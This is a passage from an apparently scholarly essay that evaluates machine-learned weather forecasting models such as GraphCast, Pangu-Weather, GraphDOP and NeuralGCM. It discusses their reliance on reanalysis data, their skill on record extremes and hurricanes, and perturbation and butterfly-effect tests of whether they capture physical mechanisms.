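Because ERA5 is partly the product of a physics-based model, a network trained on it learns from winds and pressures that already fit together much as the equations require. Most learned models also start their forecasts from a physics-based analysis. Beucler and colleagues conclude that machine learning "shifts, rather than removes" the need for physics-based models.

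The networks can do more than copy those models. A network trained on analyses learns both the drift of the short forecast and the correction from observations. If a physics-based model cools a region too much and correcting the forecast with observations restores the heat, the false cooling does not appear in the training data. The network can therefore learn to avoid that error, even though the model helped produce the data. This is probably one reason why learned models can outscore physics-based ones.

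Researchers have to train models on other data to find out how much of their skill depends on the reanalysis. The table shows how far some systems have moved away from training on reanalysis data.

| Learned model | Training data | Part played by reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, Canada, Japan, NOAA | ERA5, then recent analyses | Main source of examples |
| China | ERA5 | Only source of examples |
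| German weather service | ICON-DREAM, a different reanalysis | Only source of examples |
| Aardvark | ERA5, then gridded observations | First stage of training |
| GraphDOP | Satellite and ground-based observations | Check for outliers in some observations |

The German model doesn't use ERA5, but it still depends on physics because its reanalysis comes from the physics-based model ICON. Aardvark can start a forecast from observations, but it was first trained on ERA5.

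GraphDOP, an experimental ECMWF system, is the best test of forecasting without physical equations. It takes in 12 hours of observations and predicts the observations of the next 12 hours, without a background forecast or analysis. *GraphDOP* (2024) describes a version trained on observations from 2004 to 2021. The developers left out winds inferred from moving clouds, because estimating the height of those clouds usually requires a physics-based forecast. However, they used ERA5 to discard some ground-based, balloon and similar readings that were far from ERA5's short forecasts.

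ECMWF's *An update on AI-DOP* nevertheless describes the results as the first skilful medium-range forecasts from observations alone. Beucler and colleagues object that even systems of this kind rely on observational products with physical modelling built in. Both positions are defensible, but the outlier check matters little here, because removing a faulty thermometer reading gives the network no information about how a low-pressure system moves.

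GraphDOP's first version forecast temperature at 2 m about as well as ECMWF's physics-based model, and its five-day errors in the tropics were smaller. It has done less well higher in the atmosphere. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) reports newer scores for the Northern Hemisphere in June 2022, when GraphDOP beat the physics-based model in the upper air at 12 hours but its errors then grew faster. GraphDOP also does less well in winter than in summer.

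Useful skill therefore does not require a reanalysis, but it is still unclear whether the best upper-air skill does. GraphDOP may lag because it lacks the physics in ERA5, or because it has fewer years of data, with large gaps, and its developers are still working out how to train it over many steps.

### A mechanism that nobody wrote down

A network might forecast well because its weights represent something equivalent to the physical equations. GraphDOP predicts detailed jet-stream winds over the Pacific, where it receives very few wind observations. It must have learned some relation between wind and the quantities that satellites measure there.

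If learned models contain the mechanisms, their success is not a case of skill without mechanism. But a defender of premise 4 cannot infer from skilful forecasts that the models contain them, because whether skill indicates mechanism is the point in dispute. The evidence has to come from experiments on the networks themselves. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) describes a separate GraphDOP that ECMWF trained on data from fewer instruments for such experiments.

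Even a favourable result would give limited support to a particular parameterisation. Many learned models use 13 vertical levels and six-hour time steps, which are longer than the life of an ordinary thunderstorm. Such a network could learn how convection changes the surrounding air over six hours without representing entrainment.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Physics-based models should have an advantage in unprecedented weather, because the equations of motion still apply above the highest temperature on record, where a neural network has no training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

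Researchers took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in the ERA5 reanalysis from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month at each of 244,450 land points. The reanalysis for 2020 contained 162,751 new heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though neighbouring points often counted the same event. The researchers then compared ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast with the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi.

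Across all weather, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than ECMWF's physics-based model at most lead times, and all three learned models forecast wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, ECMWF's model had the smallest RMSE at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in short forecasts. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The results for 2018 were similar. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

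Critics replied that all three models issue a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes, which will be too low when a record high is set. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and the old record is 41 °C. The best single forecast is the average, 39 °C, but it is 3 degrees too low whenever the record is broken. The shortfall grows as the threshold for an extreme is raised.

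This explains the growing shortfall, but the physics-based model's advantage must have had another cause. A single run that picked one of the four temperatures at random would also be 3 degrees too low on average when the record was broken, and its RMSE would be 3.7 degrees instead of 3.

For temperature, much of the physics-based model's advantage seems to have come from the choice of reference. Zhang and colleagues scored the three learned models against ERA5 and the physics-based model against its own starting analyses. They also compared two operational learned models with the physics-based one on those analyses, and the physics-based model still did better. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid with each reference in turn (*Beyond the record*, 2026). In two-day forecasts of record heat and cold, all three learned models beat the physics-based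 one when scored against ERA5 and lost to it when scored against ECMWF's analyses. The physics-based model was better at forecasting the strength of record winds with either reference, so that part of the original finding looks more robust.

### Newer tests with ensembles

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ensembles instead of single forecasts. It uses two Google models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2 (another name for FGN), and scores the forecasts for 2022 against ECMWF's analyses. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome. The last column gives the range for forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead.

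| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for record heat, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | Baseline | 39–45% |
| The same, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned ensembles clearly did better. But the second row suggests that the physics-based ensemble missed so many records mainly because its local temperatures were biased and its members were too similar. A simple statistical correction can largely fix both problems, though the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

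The results also depend on the choice of reference. ECMWF's analyses contained 795,818 record-breaking cases in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost much of their advantage, and at some lead times the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations. At a lead time of three days, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% and GenCast by 7%. At three and a half days, the improvements were 19% and 16%. The station results are the strongest part of their case, because neither model was trained directly on these readings.

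Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four machine-learned ensembles on weather from 2022, using a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the previous record. When scored against ERA5, all four beat ECMWF's ensemble two days ahead, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. At ten days, their lead was 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind at two days, three beat ECMWF's ensemble and one was 29% worse.

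A model can get a better score for records without forecasting the records that occur any better. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain for record heat two days ahead came from cases in which no record fell and the physics-based ensemble had given too much probability to one. When a record did fall, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 3% worse. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting skill, but it is weak evidence that a network can extrapolate. The whole year had only 28 cases of heat more than two standard deviations beyond the record.

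After these studies, record temperatures give far less support to the claim that physics has an advantage outside past experience. The question remains open because the studies cover one year and tested different models from those Zhang and colleagues used. Physics World reports that the original group is now testing learned ensembles as well.

### Hurricanes stronger than any in training

A local record is also a fairly mild test of extrapolation for a network trained on global data, because a temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid. Sun and colleagues designed a stricter test by removing the strongest tropical storms from the training data.

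Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet five times on each of five training sets. The first was the full archive. The second left out every state in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removed roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5 and kept 75% of the archive. The third left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. The last two left out strong storms only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. Sun and colleagues then tested the 25 networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

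Networks whose training data included strong storms forecast the falling pressure fairly well, even when the archive had been randomly reduced. Networks trained without strong storms rarely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Their global RMSE and anomaly correlation were about the same as those of the other networks, so these usual scores did not reveal the problem.

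The gap was smaller when the training data included strong storms from another ocean. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, networks trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as those trained on all the data. Every training set also contained deep lows from outside the tropics, but these did not help. Their pressure can be as low as a hurricane's, but they grow from temperature contrasts, while hurricanes get their energy from the heat released by condensing vapour. FourCastNet's training seems to carry over between places but not between kinds of storm.

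This is good evidence because the researchers controlled the networks' training data. Its main weakness is that it covers only one early model, which issues single forecasts. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same limit because they learn in much the same way, but this has not yet been shown.

Learned models can also be tested with warmer oceans. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026), a post on the climate blog RealClimate, describes a project that compares learned models of the atmosphere trained on ERA5. The models work well for short forecasts, but their responses differ widely when researchers raise the ocean temperature uniformly. No observations exist for such a world, so the expected answer comes from physics-based models. Even so, the learned models disagree so much with one another that most of them must be wrong.

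Physics-based models probably have an advantage in weather far enough from past experience, since deleting hurricanes from an archive would not change their equations. The advantage is more certain for the conservation laws than for the parameterisations, because a fitted formula can fail outside its data just as a neural network can. ECMWF's old drag formula failed this way in hurricane winds. If a formula succeeds outside its data, that is better evidence for it than an ordinary good score, because nobody could have tuned it to that weather.

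## Do learned models reproduce physical mechanisms?

A network's weights have no labels, so researchers can't tell by reading them whether they contain a physical mechanism. They can instead introduce a disturbance whose physical effect is known and check the model's response. For example, if the pressure drops in one place while the air is still at rest, air should flow towards the low and turn until it circles the low. A network that only matched weather maps to the maps that usually follow them would not be expected to produce this response, because its archive contains no map with a low in still air.

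### Four disturbances

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran the first such tests on Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei. They started from the average climate of a season, which is smoother than any day in the training data. Because the network would change even this average state, they subtracted that change at every step:

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

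Here N is the network, x̄ is the average state, and f is an optional added influence, such as heating. Without a disturbance the state stays at x̄, so any change must come from the disturbance. In all four experiments, the effects spread outwards from the source. Hakim and Masanam had expected a local change to affect the whole globe at once, which nothing in the training prevents.

The first experiment heated the air over part of the tropics by 0.1 K per day. Nearby winds changed roughly as the theory of equatorial waves predicts, and a chain of highs and lows extended into both hemispheres, more strongly in the winter hemisphere. In the second experiment, a trough over the western North Pacific produced a surface low to its east and further lows behind it. The same trough produced much weaker storms in summer conditions.

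The third experiment lowered the 500 hPa height by up to 100 m around one point at 40°N and changed nothing else.

| Time | Lowest height anomaly (m) | Added wind |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −100 | None |
| 1 hour | −89 | About 5 m/s, towards the low |
| 3 hours | −74 | About 10 m/s, turning clockwise |
| 6 hours | −58 | Nearly parallel to the height contours |

At this latitude, air that starts from rest under a steady pressure force takes about 9 hours to turn 90 degrees, so the timing is roughly right. On the equator, the wind turned more slowly, and in opposite directions to the north and south, as it should.

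In the last experiment, weak lows over the tropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if their pressure started at least about 5 hPa below average. When Hakim and Masanam removed all the water vapour, a strong low that normally intensified died out instead.

The adjustment to balance is the most convincing result, because the archive contains no deep lows without wind. The dry hurricane result is weaker evidence, because storms in the archive also develop poorly in dry air, and the network could have learned that association without representing the heat that condensing vapour releases. Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier research, not with matching runs of a physics-based model, and they claim only qualitative agreement.

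### What a storm depends on

A related test starts from the outcome and asks which changes to the starting state would have affected it most. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, applied this to Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in western Europe in 2010. They used a later version of FourCastNet and calculated

∂K/∂X_i

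where K is the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay after 36 hours and X_i is one value in the starting state. The method that trains a network also yields these gradients within minutes. For comparison they had results from an earlier study, which had used the adjoint of a physics-based model, a program that traces small changes backwards through a linearised version of the equations.

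The two sets of maps were very similar. Both showed that the storm depended on a narrow band of moisture west of Portugal, and that a sharper moisture contrast across this band would strengthen the winds. When Baño-Medina and colleagues changed the starting state along the gradients, the storm grew stronger, and the opposite change weakened it by about as much. The network had seen Xynthia in training, but the storm made up only 0.01% of the samples.

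The winds the network predicted also depended on conditions high in the atmosphere. Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason for this and suspect that the network had learned a spurious correlation. Such a fault would be hard to detect from a forecast score, since the 36-hour forecast of Xynthia was good.

### Spreading a correction

In the atmosphere, temperature, pressure and wind constrain one another. If the air between 1000 and 500 hPa warms by 1 K, the layer becomes about 20 m thicker. A 20 m difference in height over 1,000 km changes the geostrophic wind by about 2 m/s. Correcting only the temperatures in a model should therefore improve its heights and winds too.

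Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) tested four learned models in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*. They let each forecast run freely for 30 days, by which time it bore little relation to the actual weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced only its temperatures with those of a reanalysis every six hours. In separate runs, they replaced only the winds. The table gives the average reduction in error in the variables they did not replace, and the effect of replacing temperature on the east–west wind near the equator.

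| Model | Average error reduction | Reduction in wind error at 2°N |
|---|---|---|
| Prithvi WxC (IBM and NASA) | 52.2% | 31% |
| Aurora (Microsoft) | 46.2% | 52% |
| FourCastNet, version 2 | 42.6% | 6% |
| GraphCast | 20.5% | −8.5% |

Replacing GraphCast's temperatures with correct ones often made its heights less accurate. When Diggikar and colleagues did this at all 37 levels, an east–west wind of almost 1,900 m/s developed near the South Pole. The wind did not develop when they left the temperatures at the top 11 levels alone. The failure does not necessarily mean that GraphCast's ordinary forecasts have the same fault, since Google designed the model for ten-day forecasts and repeatedly overwriting its temperatures is a severe disturbance.

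Charney conjectured in 1969 that a history of temperatures could determine the wind even in the tropics, and Diggikar and colleagues conclude that their results with Aurora and Prithvi WxC confirm this. That conclusion is too strong because they started every model on the same date, and the networks had learned from reanalyses, in which a physics-based model already ties wind to temperature. The experiment is better evidence about which networks have learned this connection than about the atmosphere.

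### Balance and conservation

Other researchers check whether ordinary forecasts are physically consistent. In *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, Bonavita (2023) divided Pangu-Weather's winds into the geostrophic part and the remainder, called the ageostrophic wind. The ageostrophic wind is small, but much of the rising motion that produces cloud and rain depends on it. Both parts were too weak in Pangu-Weather and weakened further during the forecast, and the ageostrophic part was also too small relative to the geostrophic. ECMWF's physics-based model stayed close to ERA5 throughout.

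Smoothing explains some of this. The usual reason given for smoothing is that a single forecast drifts towards the average of the possible outcomes, but that does not fully account for the loss of detail. Bonavita found that Pangu-Weather had lost much fine detail after 12 to 24 hours, when the average of ECMWF's ensemble still had nearly all of it.

Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, extended such checks to five models, using ten-day forecasts started on every day of 2020. The table gives some of their results at day ten. The third column is the wavelength below which a model's winds have less than half the energy of ERA5's. The fourth shows how much further the model's winds are from geostrophic balance than ERA5's, which are never in exact balance either.

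| Model | Drift in total water vapour relative to ERA5 (% per day) | Effective resolution (km) | Excess imbalance (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | −0.10 | 112 | +0.2 |
| NeuralGCM | +0.02 | 315 | −0.5 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.27 | 505 | +1.8 |
| GraphCast | +0.18 | 1,127 | +2.1 |
| FuXi | Not available | 3,128 | +28.8 |

GraphCast also lost dry air, whose total mass should barely change in ten days. The loss was tiny, equivalent to about 0.3 hPa of surface pressure over the whole forecast. NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves physical equations, lost almost none, but this is weak evidence for it because Kasteleyn and colleagues took its surface pressure from ERA5. The physics-based model's total energy drifted more than GraphCast's.

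In this study, Pangu-Weather's imbalance is slightly too large, but Bonavita found that the model's unbalanced winds were too weak. The two studies used different measures, and Bonavita's balance check averaged only three days. Apart from FuXi, the models seem to have learned geostrophic balance fairly well, though they get some details wrong.

These details can matter in dangerous weather. *ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 820 heatwaves, cold spells, heavy rain events and tropical cyclones from 2022 to 2025. It calculates physical quantities such as moisture transport from each forecast and from ERA5, then converts the difference E into a score of 100 × exp[−(E/S)²], where S sets the tolerance for error. Two forecasts of one cyclone had physics scores 9.5 points apart, although none of their 15 ordinary RMSEs differed by more than 10%.

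No model was best at everything. In heavy rain, GraphCast predicted the amount of water vapour most accurately, while the Chinese model FengWu was better at predicting how the wind transports and concentrates it. Developers could use these results to find a model's weaknesses. But the benchmark checks only whether the right structures are present, and a network could reproduce them by copying how they usually look. Introducing a disturbance and tracking the model's response tests whether it also reproduces cause and effect.

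### The missing butterfly

In 1969, Lorenz described the rapid growth of tiny errors, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect. In a physics-based model with a fine grid, such errors spoil the forecast of individual clouds within 6 to 12 hours, then spread through gravity waves and affect the largest weather systems after about two weeks.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found no sign of the butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather. Tiny starting errors grew slowly, as if better observations could extend forecasts indefinitely. This does little harm to present forecasts because today's starting errors are still large enough to make the effect negligible, according to Eos (2023), a magazine of the American Geophysical Union. Selz and Craig estimate that the effect would start to matter if those errors fell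 to about a tenth of their present size.

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) repeated the test on six learned or hybrid models. It took the differences that ECMWF uses to represent uncertainty in the starting state, shrank them to a thousandth of their size, and compared their growth with that in ICON on a 2.5 km grid. Some models again showed no rapid growth. In others tiny errors did grow fast, but only because the programs produced numerical noise, so the speed of growth alone would have wrongly suggested that these models had the right physics. For some of them, the result depended on whether the program ran on a graphics processor or an ordinary one.

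Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four models designed to produce ensembles, including GenCast, ECMWF's learned ensemble and a version of NeuralGCM. In all four, the differences between ensemble members spread from small scales to large ones, as they should. The paper also reports that the models do not reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors well. At a wavelength of about 400 km, though, the evidence for this comes from NeuralGCM alone. Its members started with much too little spread at that scale, and the spread did not grow. The other three models already had about as much spread as possible there, so they could not show rapid growth.

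Chen and colleagues also found that GenCast and ECMWF's learned ensemble built up energy at small scales, while the physics-based ensemble lost energy there. They interpret the loss as energy moving to larger scales, although friction could account for part of it. The learned ensembles had about the right amount of energy at each scale, so checking those amounts alone would not have revealed the difference.

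### Networks that forecast the past

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, connect the missing butterfly effect in learned models with the models' skill. They first trained networks to predict yesterday's weather from today's by swapping the input and target in each training pair, and kept the rest of the training the same.

With ERA5 data, the forward network's anomaly correlation for 500 hPa height stayed above 0.6 for 9.1 days, while the backward network's stayed above that level for 6.5 days into the past.

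Running the weather equations backwards should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information. Suppose mixing halves the amplitude of a temperature wave in a day. It acts four times as fast on a wave half as long, which shrinks to a sixteenth of its amplitude, and sixteen times as fast on a wave a quarter as long, which shrinks to 1/65,536. Running the equations backwards has to enlarge each wave by the factor it shrank, so an imperceptible error in the shortest wave grows 65,536-fold in a day and soon ruins the calculation.

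ERA5 might have been a special case because observations keep correcting it, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model that runs without observations. Backward forecasting worked there too, although the gap between forward and backward skill was even larger. Neither the forward nor the backward networks showed a butterfly effect.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspected that the training data were too coarse. To test this, they used a set of equations that Lorenz devised, in which 8 slow variables, representing the large-scale flow, interact with 256 fast ones, representing small processes such as convection. Solving these equations forwards gives a butterfly effect, and solving them backwards fails quickly. The team trained 12 networks of the same design on different versions of the output. Some versions contained only the slow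 variables and others contained all the variables, at intervals of one, five or ten steps of the original calculation.

| | Slow variables only, every tenth step | All variables, every step |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of the slow variables | Accurate | Errors about 7 times larger |
| Growth of tiny errors | Slow, at a fixed rate | Very fast at first, as in a butterfly effect |
| Backward forecasts | Skilful | Failed |

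The networks with complete data behaved more like the true system but forecast it less accurately. The comparison was well controlled because only the training data changed. The result also counts against the idea that training to minimize squared error removes the butterfly effect, since all 12 networks were trained that way.

The last experiment used Pangu-Weather itself, which consists of four networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Its developers meant the shorter steps only to fill the gaps between the longer ones, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network continuously. With 24-hour steps, tiny errors grew slowly and forecasts of 500 hPa height stayed useful for 9.3 days. With 1-hour steps, the smallest errors grew fastest and spread to larger scales, roughly as in ICON, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

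Some of this lost skill may come simply from taking more steps, because each step adds the network's own error. The 1-hour network takes 48 steps to forecast two days, whereas the 24-hour network covers nine days in nine steps. The Lorenz experiment suggests that the number of steps does not fully explain the faster error growth, because networks given only the slow variables mostly kept their slow error growth even with the shortest step. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the 1-hour network has the real butterfly effect. It produces too much variation at the smallest scales, and its errors do not necessarily grow fastest where it is raining, whereas errors in physics-based models do.

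Their explanation is that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small, fast processes on the large-scale flow without simulating the processes themselves. A thunderstorm that grows and dies between two training maps still affects the second map, so the network can learn its usual effect. The network doesn't have to locate the storm, so it avoids the errors that would come from misplacing it. Similarly, the backward network only estimates which large-scale map probably came before, without reversing the mixing of the air.

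If the results from the two Pangu-Weather networks are right, forecasts can improve while a model's physics becomes less realistic. The network with the better forecasts is the one in which errors grow less physically. This seriously weakens the inference from good 500 hPa forecasts that a learned model represents convection. The experiments mainly concern small-scale error growth and the direction of time, so they do not show that every physical improvement reduces skill. Many weather models reasonably leave sound waves out of their equations, but sound waves hardly affect the weather, whereas small-scale convection does.

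### NeuralGCM in a warmer world

NeuralGCM keeps the primitive equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for convection, clouds, radiation and other unresolved processes. If a learned model fails because it lacks the equations of motion, this hybrid should do better.

Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, tested a coarse version of the hybrid model with a grid spacing of 2.8 degrees. They ran it from the starting conditions of 526 winter storms over the North Pacific. The simulated storms developed and moved roughly as realistically as those in physics-based climate models, but they covered too large an area. They then gave the model the sea temperatures of strong El Niño and La Niña years, which change the weather far from the tropical Pacific. It produced the right general pattern of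 changes but made them too strong, and it only partly captured how El Niño's effects differ from the exact opposite of La Niña's.

The researchers then raised the sea temperatures given to the network by up to 4 K everywhere. Observed sea temperatures rarely vary by more than 2 K in most places, so the larger changes took the network outside its training data. Global average temperature and rainfall, and the main winds of the lower atmosphere, responded much as they do in physics-based climate models. The response of the stratosphere and the warming at upper levels differed from those models.

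Upper-level warming in the tropics depends strongly on convection, which the network represents. The pattern of success and failure is therefore consistent with the idea that the equations remain accurate in a warmer world better than the learned part does. It does not prove this, because the correct answer is unknown and the comparison models themselves use uncertain convection formulas. Chen and colleagues also held the global average surface pressure fixed to keep the model stable, so this experiment could not test whether the model conserves mass without that constraint.

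NeuralGCM also lacked the butterfly effect in the 2026 tests, even though it includes physical equations. Its grid is too coarse to represent thunderstorms, so the rapid early growth of small errors would have to come from its neural network.

### Mechanism or imitation

Some parts of physics-based models only imitate the effects of a mechanism, so the objection would be weaker than it sounds if a sceptic said the same of a network that passed all these tests. ECMWF's convection formula, for example, uses an imaginary plume but can still represent how dry air weakens storms. A model should be judged on whether it gives the right result when conditions change, and whether it reaches that result through the right intermediate steps.

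By this standard, there is decent evidence that Pangu-Weather represents the adjustment of wind to pressure. It produced the correct sequence from a state unlike its training data, and the result changed correctly at the equator. Few other explanations would predict all of this. The evidence that learned models represent convection is much weaker, because they miss the rapid error growth that convection causes.

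Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, raise the possibility that learned models solve physical equations of their own. If so, a network could represent a mechanism without containing anything a physicist would recognise as, for example, the Coriolis force. Ben-Bouallègue similarly describes the trained weights as rules that machines can apply but people cannot read, and argues that scientists need to test these rules as they would a new theory.

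Some of the most useful tests are difficult to run on a network. In a physics-based model, a developer can switch off the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses, while leaving the vapour in place, to see whether a hurricane depends on that heat. Pangu-Weather has no separate term for the heat, so Hakim and Masanam could remove only the vapour. Their test therefore does not show whether the network represents the heating or just the association between moist air and strong storms.

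Removing examples from the training data is another way to separate the two. Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet networks without strong tropical storms, and the networks failed to forecast such storms, although the training data still contained many weaker ones. A kilogram of condensing vapour releases about the same heat in a weak storm as in a strong one, but whatever these networks had learned about hurricanes did not extend far beyond their data.
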